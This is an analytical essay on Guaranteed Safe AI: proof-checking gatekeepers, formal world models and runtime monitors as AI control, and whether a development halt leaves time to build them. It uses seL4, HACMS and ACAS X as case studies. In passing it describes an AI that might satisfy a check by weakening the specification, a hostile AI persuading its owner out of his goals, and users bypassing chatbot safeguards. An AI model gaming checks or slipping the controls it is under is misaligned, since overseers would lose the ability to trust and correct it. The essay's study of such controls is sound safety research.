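# Whether formal world models could make AI safe to deploy in the open world before a development halt ends

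## What a formal world model guarantees and what a halt would add

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling advanced AI systems by mathematical proof. People would describe an AI system's surroundings mathematically, specify acceptable outcomes in the same terms, and let the system act only where a proof shows that the outcome will be acceptable in the world as described. The name comes from a 2024 position paper by seventeen researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wrote it because they were dissatisfied with the usual approach of testing AI systems and fixing whatever problems the testers find. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day.

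A halt is an agreed stop, binding on several states, to the development of more capable general AI, with an end date or a condition for ending it. Some people who favour a halt want the time spent on formal world models. Their critics doubt that anyone can describe physical and social reality well enough for proofs based on such models to mean much. The dispute is partly about the mathematics and partly about whether the work could be finished before a halt ends.

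### The components, and one action that passes through them

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI in terms of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The formal world model describes mathematically how the AI system and its surroundings can behave, and it has to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification. The specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The authors think that, ideally, a society would settle it by collective deliberation. The verifier checks a proof that an action, or the program choosing the actions, meets the specification in the model. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, uses the word gatekeeper for the component between the AI system and the world that lets through only what has a valid proof.

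Suppose an AI controller runs a water tank that holds 100 litres and now contains 60. In the world model, inflow never exceeds 5 litres a minute, and the specification requires the level to stay at or below 100 litres. The controller proposes to open the inlet for six minutes and submits a one-line proof that the level will reach at most 60 + 6 × 5 = 90 litres. The verifier checks the proof, and the gatekeeper opens the inlet. For a ten-minute opening, the same calculation gives 110 litres. No proof exists, so the inlet stays shut, even if the actual inflow that day would be too slow to overfill the tank.

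The gatekeeper examines the proposed action, not the controller that proposed it, so the controller could be a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody understands. This avoids the first objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and says he declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper. He argues, correctly, that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues put the trusted part of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to read, whatever the length of the proof.

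The verifier may establish only an upper limit on the probability of a violation, rather than prove that the system is safe. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the possible guarantees from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof concise enough for a person to follow). It considers guarantees strong from level 8, where a finite amount of checking comes with a known limit on what it has missed.

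"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates world models on a separate scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a black-box simulator produced by machine learning. Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Engineers already write adequate models by hand where they know or control the surroundings. The paper concedes that hand-written models may never be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with people, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For these, it proposes using machine learning, or language models that write readable programs, to supply the model.

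### Sound models and exact models

The tank model is a poor forecast, but that doesn't weaken the proof. If real inflow varies between 2 and 4 litres a minute, the tank will hold between 72 and 84 litres after six minutes, while the model gives only "at most 90". A model is a sound overapproximation if it includes every behaviour that can occur, even if it also includes some that can't. Whatever holds for all the behaviours in the model then holds for the real ones.

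An exact-looking model can fail where this crude one succeeds. If an engineer measures the inflow at 3 litres a minute and writes that figure into the model, it predicts exactly 78 litres, which is wrong as soon as the pressure rises a little. The crude model also fails if its ceiling is wrong. If inflow reaches 8 litres a minute, the level after six minutes is 60 + 48 = 108 litres and the tank overflows. The proof's arithmetic is still correct, but the proof no longer applies to the real tank.

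An engineer can make the model safer by raising the ceiling, but the verifier will then permit fewer useful actions. It can pass a filling of up to eight minutes with a ceiling of 5 litres a minute, but only four minutes with a ceiling of 10. If an engineer who knows nothing about the plumbing writes 100 to be safe, the model is sound, but the inlet may open for only 24 seconds.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to model people by nondeterminism, because they doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. The model contains a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the action is safe for each of them. For example, if a worker can turn the tap anywhere between shut and 5 litres a minute, the verifier can prove the tank safe without modelling the worker's psychology, but the proof fails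 if the worker might also bring a hose.

Participants in an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues disagreed about how much this kind of conservatism can achieve. One critic argued that it helps very little, because most of the work is in building a model that predicts anything well. For example, a gatekeeper for software needs a model that can tell safe code from code with a hidden, exploitable flaw. If the model cannot, a cautious gatekeeper never runs any code. The critic thought that telling safe code from flawed code probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the guarded AI system has. A defender replied that the model need only predict the variables in the specification, over the range of outputs that the system may produce. Engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modeling the earth's climate. The critic was not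 persuaded, because a safety variable can depend on the rest of the world through any number of intermediate steps.

Both sides are partly right, because how much of the world must be modeled depends on the specification. Proving that an AI never sends data outside a given channel requires a model of the channel and the hardware around it, but to prove that no person comes to harm, the model must cover nearly everything the AI's action affects.

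Some safe actions will fail the check however good the model is. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a preprint, proves this for guardrails that check computer programs. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every program with a given dangerous behaviour, and complete if it blocks no others. Unless all programs have the behaviour or none do, no algorithm can be both sound and complete, because it would have to decide correctly for every program whether it has the behaviour, which is impossible. A finite blacklist cannot even be sound, because infinitely many programs have the behaviour. Despite the preprint's title, the theorem does not rule out the gatekeeper design, because a gatekeeper that blocks everything without a proof of safety is not meant to be complete. The theorem does not establish how many useful actions the gatekeeper would block along with the harmful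 ones, which is a practical matter.

### The model gap

The difference between what the model allows and what the world does is the model gap. Harm can come about while reality stays within the behaviours that the model allows, or after reality has left them, and adding the two chances gives a general limit:

P(harm) ≤ *b* + *g*

Here *b* is the limit that the verifier has established inside the model, and *g* is the probability that conditions fall outside the model while the guarantee is in force. For the tank, *b* is zero because the arithmetic covers every inflow up to 5 litres a minute. The only remaining risk is *g*, the chance that the inflow exceeds that rate. Measuring the pipe and the pump might change *g*, but a better proof would not.

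*g* grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an action proven safe over *n* steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of leaving the model is at most 0.6 per cent over six steps, but the limit rises to about 63 per cent over a thousand steps, which makes the guarantee too weak to be of much use. If ε is one in a million, the limit over a thousand steps is only 0.1 per cent. These figures are upper limits, and reality can leave the model without anyone being harmed. But ε itself has to be estimated from experience rather than proven, and there is little experience of surroundings that nobody has met before.

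Estimating it is harder still when somebody is trying to make the model fail. Omohundro, one of the most confident advocates of the approach, gives the example of steel beams. Mechanical engineers have good models of how a beam bends, but an adversary who can tamper with its manufacture can make a beam that doesn't fit those models. He concludes that the formal model has to include the ways its own assumptions could fail, which makes it larger.

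One remedy is a runtime monitor, a component that compares observations with the model during operation and triggers a fallback when the two disagree. If a flow meter on the tank is read every minute and water enters at 8 litres a minute, the first reading contradicts the model when the level is 68 litres, leaving four minutes to close the valve. Hatfield-Dodds, who likes monitors, has remarked that planning for one would be pointless if its designers believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but the design is consistent because the proof deals with *b* and the monitor with part of *g*. Relying on the monitor does mean assuming that the meter works, that the valve closes, and that the trouble develops slowly enough for a reading to catch it. A burst water main could do its damage between readings, and some harms are irreversible by the time an instrument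 registers them.

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that someone must still convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Even with a world model, a specification and a verifier, he says, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." He would rather see the same effort go directly into threat modelling, where people list what worries them and argue about why each item would or would not be a problem.

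Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this charge, arguing that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the real world that could be false, and that a world model has the advantage of making those beliefs explicit. Nora Ammann, a co-author, later gave the paper's critics the same reply and added that people can audit an explicit model in a way they cannot audit assumptions hidden in training data. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible.

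That last argument proves less than they need. It shows that a dangerous machine could contain a good predictor, but not that people could read the predictor or prove theorems about it, and the authors themselves accept that readability and accuracy may conflict. The reply about assumptions is better, because it shows that formal methods are not alone in depending on assumptions about the world. But it does not make *g* any smaller, and writing the assumptions down helps only as far as somebody can check them. A plumber can confirm in an afternoon that "inflow never exceeds 5 litres a minute". A model of a hospital might contain a million such statements, many of them about people, and an auditor who cannot get through them is not much better off than one with no list. Defenders also argue, more narrowly, that only a limited set of dangerous actions needs a proof, which would shorten the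 list a great deal if true.

### Why a halt enters the argument

A model of a tank takes a minute to write, but models of laboratories, power grids and the people in them would take far longer, and developers would meanwhile go on building more capable systems. A halt would stop that development while the models were written. Omohundro connected a halt with this work in August 2024, in an exchange beneath an essay he had written with Ben Goldhaber. The essay listed projects in provable safety and dismissed a pause as unstable because China or another country could press ahead if the United States stopped.

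A commenter pressed him on the scale of those projects. He was almost certainly Wei Dai: he cited as his own the 2012 essay *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, whose author says that he wrote the Crypto++ cryptography library, and Dai wrote that library. The commenter had taken the plan to be one for keeping AI provably safe all the way to superhuman ability. When he asked how anyone would formalise social systems, Omohundro spoke of giving exact form to mechanisms such as prediction markets and new voting rules. That might be feasible, the commenter answered, but it would do nothing about AI-designed bioweapons, and he did not see how so modest a programme could serve as an alternative to pausing AI. (On another forum a correspondent describes a pause as Dai's "plan A".)

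Omohundro replied that the modest projects were only a first stage, but that nobody could build the more ambitious ones without them. He wrote that he would welcome a pause if one were possible, and that he had signed a public letter asking for one. But he expected a pause to bring a short delay at best. A delay has lasting value only if people use it, and he proposed using it to work out all the pieces of provable safety.

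On this account the halt and the proofs depend on each other, and the remaining disagreement is about whether the proofs could be ready in time and would cover enough. The commenter had doubts based on his own field, cryptography. He said researchers there took decades to settle formal definitions of much simpler ideas than safety, and they still find published proofs that are wrong or that correctly prove the wrong property. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* contains an example of the second problem. A man builds an impregnable fortress round his property, and a hostile AI talks him out of his own goals with a false but irresistible argument. He has arguably lost his property, but no lock has failed, so a specification about locks would not be violated. This failure is separate from the model gap, because even with a perfect model, the specification can leave out what the people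 who wrote it cared about. Extra years might help with this, but progress would depend on philosophy as well as engineering.

Besides giving engineers time, a halt would stop the AI system behind the gatekeeper from growing more capable, so they would not have to guess at the range of actions their model must cover. But a halt that also stopped progress in AI tools for writing verified programs would remove part of the speed on which the plan relies. Omohundro and Goldhaber advised against putting large efforts into building with the tools of 2024, because they expected that within two years an AI system might produce in an afternoon a verified program that took a team a year in 2024. A treaty could in principle exempt the kind of system that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, which learns only mathematics and computer science and acts only on a theorem prover. The slow physical work would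 remain even if proofs became faster. Another participant in the 2024 exchange estimated that the whole programme would take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. He worried about the time it takes to change programmers' habits and replace physical infrastructure.

Estimates like that one are guesses, and proposals for a halt differ widely in length, so the record of actual attempts is more useful than either. For each attempt, the relevant facts are what the builders modeled and proved, what they left out, and how long the work took. A strong theorem about a very small world may be of little use outside it. Most of *g* lies in the omissions, which often come to light only when an attacker or an accident exposes them. Time has to be counted in both calendar years and person-years (one person's work for one year), because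 a halt is measured in calendar years and twenty people cannot always finish twenty person-years of proof in one year.

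## The seL4 kernel: proofs about software

Software is the easiest part of the world to model, because a program is already a precise description of what a computer should do. The seL4 kernel shows how far proof can go under those conditions, and how much work it takes. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, with unrestricted access to the hardware. It decides which programs run, which memory each may use and which other programs each may send messages to, so a single error in it can undo every protection above it. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to the few functions that need those privileges. A team in Sydney, at the research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales, finished proving it correct in 2009. A gatekeeper would need to run on something like seL4, because an AI system that could overwrite the gatekeeper's memory could act without submitting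 proofs.

### From specification to C code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes three versions of the kernel, all represented as mathematical objects in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, defines the effect of every request a program can make, but not how the kernel produces it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and translated it automatically into this specification. The lowest-level version is the kernel itself, 8,700 lines of C. The programmers wrote it by hand for speed, then read it into the prover together with a formal account of what each C statement does.

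The theorem connecting them is about refinement. One version refines another if it never does anything the other does not allow. For example, if the specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, the C code may always choose the one that has waited longest, but it may never choose one that isn't ready. To prove refinement, the team defined a relation that pairs states of the C program with states of the specification. They then showed that whenever the C program moves from a state *s* to a state *s′*, and *s* is paired with σ, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ that is paired with *s′*. If the two start out paired, the C code will therefore do only what the specification allows, however long it runs. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the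 abstract one.

Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every call to the kernel. They took 80 per cent of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. There are more than 150 invariants, and the team had to show that every kernel operation preserves each one, even operations that seem unrelated to it.

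As long as its assumptions hold, the theorem implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no malformed request can subvert it. The theorem also covers every program that might run on the kernel. Nobody had to model those programs individually, because the model lets a user program change any memory it can reach, in any way. This is a sound overapproximation, like letting the worker turn the tap anywhere between shut and 5 litres a minute, but it is much better founded because the processor confines a program to a short list of possible moves. The proof would still hold if the program were an AI system cleverer than the people who wrote the kernel.

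The same team later proved two security properties of seL4, integrity (no program can change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (no program can learn another's data without authorisation). *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports these proofs and another showing that the compiled machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The team proved integrity for the short abstract specification and used refinement to extend the result to the code. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what they think a direct proof about the C would have needed.

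### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 project lists its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. On ARM processors, the proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, which the kernel uses to start and finish each call and to control the hardware directly. They also assume the correctness of some 1,200 lines of boot code, which must put the kernel into a correct initial state before the theorem applies. The hardware must behave as the model predicts and must not have been tampered with. The kernel must manage the processor's caches properly. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or behave correctly, because they could overwrite the kernel.

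The models in the 2014 work also omit time. A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, for example because another program has pushed the first program's data out of a shared cache. The confidentiality theorem therefore gives very little assurance against such leaks, which Klein and colleagues name as known channels. The seL4 researchers have since designed mechanisms to close these channels. Liang was still working on part of the proof for those mechanisms in a student thesis, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025), thirteen years after the team completed the confidentiality theorem.

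In the limit P(harm) ≤ *b* + *g*, the seL4 proofs make *b* zero, leaving only *g*. The kernel's history shows unusually clearly what *g* consists of. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, in testing or in use, but that small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code in the kernel: the hardware assumptions, the compiler assumptions and the boot code. This is the project's own account, but outsiders found the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that researchers who tested compilers with random programs found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part that its author had not yet verified and in its model of the hardware.

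### The price of a thousand lines

The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could use again. Writing the kernel took 2.2. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C, because the proof leaves out the boot code and the assembly. Dividing by that figure gives these rates:

| Work | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 verified lines |
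|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Correctness proof, with tools | 20 | 2.7 |
| Correctness proof, without tools | 11 | 1.5 |
| The team's estimate for a similar new kernel, proof only | 6 | 0.8 |
| All proofs by 2014, with tools | 29 | 3.9 |

The last row adds the 2014 paper's figures for security, machine code, system configuration and one large optimisation. It keeps the same number of lines, although the kernel had changed somewhat. The 2009 proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each verified line of C. By 2014 the proofs and specifications together came to 480,000 lines. A table in Fisher and colleagues' article pairs those 480,000 lines with 13 person-years of work. That figure covers writing the kernel and the original proof but not the tools or the later proofs, so it understates the effort.

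These rates don't transfer well to other projects. According to the same table, the team behind certiKOS, another small kernel, verified 2,000 lines in one person-year, or 0.5 person-years per thousand lines. RockSalt, which checks untrusted programs for a web browser, has 100 lines of code and took almost two person-years, or close to 20 per thousand lines. The effort depends less on the number of lines than on how much each line interacts with the rest.

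Calendar time is also hard to shorten. The confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months over 21 months, or about two people at a time. More staff might have helped, but there were few to hire. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that estimated the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

Changes to a verified system require further verification. When the seL4 team added a system call that only bundled existing ones, it took a day to build and about a week to verify. Another addition, a permission that a program can use only once, to reply to a message, affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof. Verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, 17 per cent of the original effort. Kernel developers can at least decide when the kernel changes, whereas a model of a hospital or a port would need revising whenever the hospital or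 port changed.

### HACMS: attackers against a verified kernel

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested seL4 against professional attackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which ran in three eighteen-month phases. The aircraft project alone cost US$18 million, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. The project used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots.

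DARPA first gave a red team of penetration testers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The testers took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. They could also have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team.

In the first phase, engineers rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code. They proved that the software makes no memory errors, discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. These properties are narrower than those proved for seL4. Verifying the code as thoroughly as seL4 would have taken more than 200 person-years at seL4's rate, including work on tools, or more than 60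 at the seL4 team's optimistic estimate for a repeat. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but could not break in by radio.

For the second phase, the engineers put seL4 on the computer that handles communications and ran an ordinary Linux system with camera software beside the critical code. The red team received administrator rights over the Linux system, as if a first attack had already succeeded. While a quadcopter was flying, they wrecked the camera software but could not break out of the Linux partition or disrupt the flight. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked its mission computer. The helicopter stayed on course, and the pilot did not touch the controls.

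Proofs covered only part of the software on these aircraft, as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The table combines their account with Fisher and colleagues' description of the third phase.

| Component | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4, on the communications computer of both aircraft | Proofs of correct function and of isolation |
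| eChronos, operating system of the quadcopter's flight computer | Formally verified |
| VxWorks, operating system of the helicopter's flight computer | No proof; isolated from the outside by the other computer |
| Flight and communication code in Ivory, a restricted programming language | Free of memory errors, though not necessarily correct |
| Geofence, which stops the aircraft leaving a set area | Proof of correct function |
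| Linux and the camera software | None |

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument joining these pieces into a claim about the whole aircraft remained informal. The red team's failure therefore adds evidence that the theorems don't provide, because the testers could look for gaps between the pieces. Twelve weeks of failed attempts is still much weaker evidence than a proof, although the testers had far more access than a real attacker would.

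For the exercise, DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to it, though the later flights did include planted malware. Radio jamming was out of scope. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorised user may order the aircraft to do anything, including crash, and they saw no straightforward defence against someone who steals an authorised user's identity. These assumptions are sensible for a military drone, but they leave out the case that worries people about advanced AI. An AI system confined to the camera partition would be in the red team's position, and the kernel's proven isolation would contain it. If the AI's job were to fly the aircraft, its orders would be authorised, and the kernel would deliver them faithfully.

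The geofence comes closer to a gatekeeper, because it overrides any command that would take the aircraft out of its permitted area, whoever gave it. But its designers had to state the forbidden outcome in terms the aircraft can measure, and the result depends on the aircraft measuring its position accurately.

### The Mars lander

One critic of Guaranteed Safe AI makes a similar point using the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its code. Their proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere or hardware faults in the computer, such as a short circuit or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the critic attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure to software. On those figures, flawless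 software would lower the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

The 20 per cent figure deserves little weight. The critic takes it from a single analysis of mission risks, and a share of the risk across many missions is a poor guide to any one landing. A proof might also remove less than the whole share, because software that meets its specification exactly can still crash a spacecraft if the specification is wrong. But the critic's argument doesn't depend on the figure, because a proof about code can prove something about a landing only if somebody also has a sound model of parachutes, dust and thin air.

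Proofs about software can still be useful for physical safety. HACMS benefited from them by choosing properties that lie almost wholly inside the computer. For example, whether an unauthorised command can reach the flight controls depends on code and wiring. Nobody in the programme claimed to have proved that the helicopter would stay in the air, which depends on the wind.

### How much of the work AI can take over

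People needed twenty person-years to write the proofs for 7,500 lines of code. Machines now write many such proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, a November talk, the physicist Tegmark (2025) gave results for what he calls vericoding. A person writes a formal specification, and an AI system has to produce both a program and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the result, so a wrong answer wastes time but does no harm.

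The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Some of the difference probably comes from the languages. Dafny passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof usually has to set out more of the argument. Rust is a systems programming language and needs an additional tool for proofs. Tegmark reported that the success rate on an easier task, proving that an existing program meets its specification, rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. He expected all these numbers to improve soon, and AI systems can now do better.

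A benchmark success rate cannot be converted into person-years, because benchmark exercises are separate and come with their specifications, whereas an invariant in seL4 must hold after every kernel operation. *Intent Formalization* (March 2026), a paper on turning what users want into formal specifications, described systems that turn informal prose into verified code, but it listed scaling beyond benchmark problems as an open challenge. When Tegmark spoke, his group was verifying the messaging app Signal as its test on a larger system.

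Even so, automating the proofs could have saved most of the effort that went into seL4. The abstract specification took four person-months and the executable one three, while the proofs specific to the kernel took 11 person-years. If an AI system had supplied those proofs, the team would have needed only to write the two specifications and spend 2.2 person-years on design and programming, under three person-years in all. The British government's Safeguarded AI programme has since turned towards cybersecurity, where it is easiest to reduce effort in this way. How much AI-written proofs would shorten the whole task in other domains depends on how much of that task is proof.

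### The specification as the remaining work

The team spent four person-months on the specification, but it was not yet right. While proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one, they changed the abstract version about 300 times and the executable version about 200 times. Roughly half of those changes corrected real errors in the algorithms or the design. Through the proof, the team also worked out what they meant the kernel to do. An AI prover could find the same mismatches in an afternoon, but someone would still have to decide in each case whether the code or the specification was at fault. An AI told only to make the two agree might do so by weakening the specification.

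A refinement proof cannot find an error that the code and the specification share. Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification, and they agreed that it does not guarantee the behaviour a user expects. To address this, the team set out to prove that the specification has properties people care about, such as confidentiality. In trying, they found ways for information to leak that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel does not fully separate one program's hardware interrupts from another's. The code followed the specification, which allowed the leak. The theorem the team eventually proved applies only to systems that switch off all interrupts except the timer's.

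Software is easier to verify when people can say briefly what it should do. Fisher and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the CompCert compiler took only three person-years. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the original program does, but nobody has found a similarly concise definition of a correct microkernel. The designers of both could still choose how their software should behave and write it down. The user of an ordinary program usually has only a rough idea of what it should do in unusual cases, and often works out the rest only after it does something they didn't want.

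*Intent Formalization* uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user wants and what a program does, and concludes, "The intent gap is the bottleneck". The paper reports that language models can also write specifications at every level of formality, that automatic measures can judge the quality of a specification as well as experts do, and that developers who clarify their intent interactively make fewer mistakes on benchmark problems. But validating a specification is harder to automate than checking a proof, because the specification has to be compared with what the user wants. The paper's open problems include deciding which points are worth asking the user about and expressing what a change to an existing program is meant to achieve.

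AI agents that carry out requests made in ordinary language usually have no complete specification. *Agents as Software* (2026), a September paper on applying programming-language methods to such agents, describes their behaviour as probabilistic and only partly specified. It proposes logics for stating what an agent should do, along with pre-deployment checks on its prompts, plans and tools. It aims to make agents' behaviour more explicit and easier to inspect, which is a much more modest goal than proving a theorem about the code, as the seL4 team did for 7,500 lines of C.

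## Collision avoidance in aircraft and cars

The proofs for seL4 and the HACMS aircraft left out the physical environment, such as wind. A proof of collision avoidance has to include it, because the property to prove is that two moving vehicles never come too close. Collision avoidance is still a favourable case for formal world models, because the specification takes one line, the physics has been known for centuries, and a few numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft. Roads are harder to model because they are full of people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

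### Two aircraft flying straight

Large passenger aircraft carry a device that detects other aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing the first such system, TCAS, in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Its designers reasoned from the geometry of flight paths. ACAS X is a complete redesign that looks up its advice in a huge table. A computer fills in the table beforehand, using estimates of how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alarms. Every second, ACAS X can issue a new instruction from a set of 16, all vertical, such as "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more" or "do not climb". It can also report that no action is needed.

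In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) set out to find where this advice is safe. The FAA sponsored the research, and the team worked closely with the system's designers. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Other aircraft must therefore stay outside a flat disc around the aircraft that carries ACAS X.

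Their model assumes that ACAS X has the exact position and velocity of both aircraft. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed and never reacts. The equipped aircraft also keeps its heading and horizontal speed, but its pilot can change its vertical speed. The pilot starts to obey an instruction within five seconds and accelerates towards the required rate at a quarter of gravity or more. Since both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, the team could prove that every encounter in three dimensions reduces to a head-on one in a vertical plane. Three equations then describe the motion:

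*r*′ = −*c*,  *h*′ = −*v*,  *v*′ = *a*

Here *r* is the horizontal distance, *c* the constant closing speed, *h* the intruder's relative height, *v* the equipped aircraft's relative vertical speed, and *a* any vertical acceleration that complies with the instruction.

For each instruction, the team worked out a safe region, the set of situations in which obeying the instruction cannot lead to a near collision. They did so by tracing the path of an aircraft that responds as slowly as the instruction allows. After an instruction to climb, for example, this aircraft accelerates upward at exactly a quarter of gravity until it reaches 1,500 feet a minute and then holds that rate. A pilot who obeys is never below this path, so a near collision is impossible if the intruder always stays below the disc or to one side as the disc moves along the path.

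Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height when one is told to climb. A pilot who reacts at once gains 100 feet in 5.6 seconds, so the instruction is safe if the aircraft will take longer than that to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Another version of the model adds a delay, during which the pilot may accelerate up or down at a third of gravity. A pilot who spends three seconds accelerating downwards needs about 17 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder. A sound overapproximation has to allow for this case, so it rejects an instruction to climb given ten seconds before the aircraft come that close, even though most real pilots would gain the height in time.

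The team used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved that no near collision occurs if the encounter starts in a safe region and every later instruction is safe when ACAS X issues it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to instructions that are safe only if a later one corrects them. Most of the work was simplifying arithmetic, because the formulas had 18 variables and the prover's automatic methods could not handle them without help.

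### Fifteen billion counterexamples

The theorem is about the safe regions and does not depend on ACAS X. To check whether ACAS X stays within these regions, the team compared them with its advice at each of the 648,591,384,375 points for which the table stores scores. For the 2016 paper, this took about eight days on 480 processor cores. For a pilot who responds after three seconds, the 2015 comparison found that the advice was outside the safe region at 2.3 per cent of the points (about 15 billion counterexamples), although a safe instruction was available. The other 97.7 per cent are not all safe, because they include situations in which no instruction would have been safe.

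In one counterexample, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. Without an instruction, they would pass through each other's altitude well before they met horizontally. ACAS X issues "do not climb", the pilot levels off, and a near collision follows about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the designers began improving. In another case, ACAS X gives no instruction when the aircraft are about seven seconds from horizontal conflict, and an instruction issued a second later is too late for a pilot who takes three seconds to respond.

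Many of the counterexamples are false alarms, because the 2015 model assumes that the pilot follows an instruction forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct its advice a few seconds later. The comparison could also miss real faults. ACAS X interpolates between the points in its table, so Jeannin and colleagues call their check a thorough test rather than a verification. They also left out encounters with several intruders and the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight when the ground is near or the other aircraft also has ACAS X.

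The assumption that pilots obey TCAS has failed in practice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller. The model does not cover a pilot who does this, or an intruder aircraft that turns.

Later work relaxed the assumption about the intruder. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. Researchers have also tried to make such models easier to revise. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (May 2026) uses the first Jeannin model as a case study in restructuring a verified model while reusing its safety proof. Reusing proofs this way would reduce the kind of re-verification effort that the seL4 team faced.

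### Neural networks in place of the table

The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, needs more than two gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Earlier versions of the system were tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network gives advice for a continuous range of situations, and no number of simulations can rule out bad advice in the situations between those tested.

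*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool of the same name that searches the whole range of inputs. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and 300 hidden nodes in six layers, or about 13,000 connections if the layers are equal in size. A node passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Fixing which of the two each node does turns the network into a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve easily, but 300 nodes allow 2^300 combinations. Reluplex leaves the nodes undecided at first. It looks for an input that would violate the property, lets some nodes temporarily break the rule for their output, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only when the repairs to a node keep failing. The paper reports that splitting on about a tenth of the nodes often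 settled all the others.
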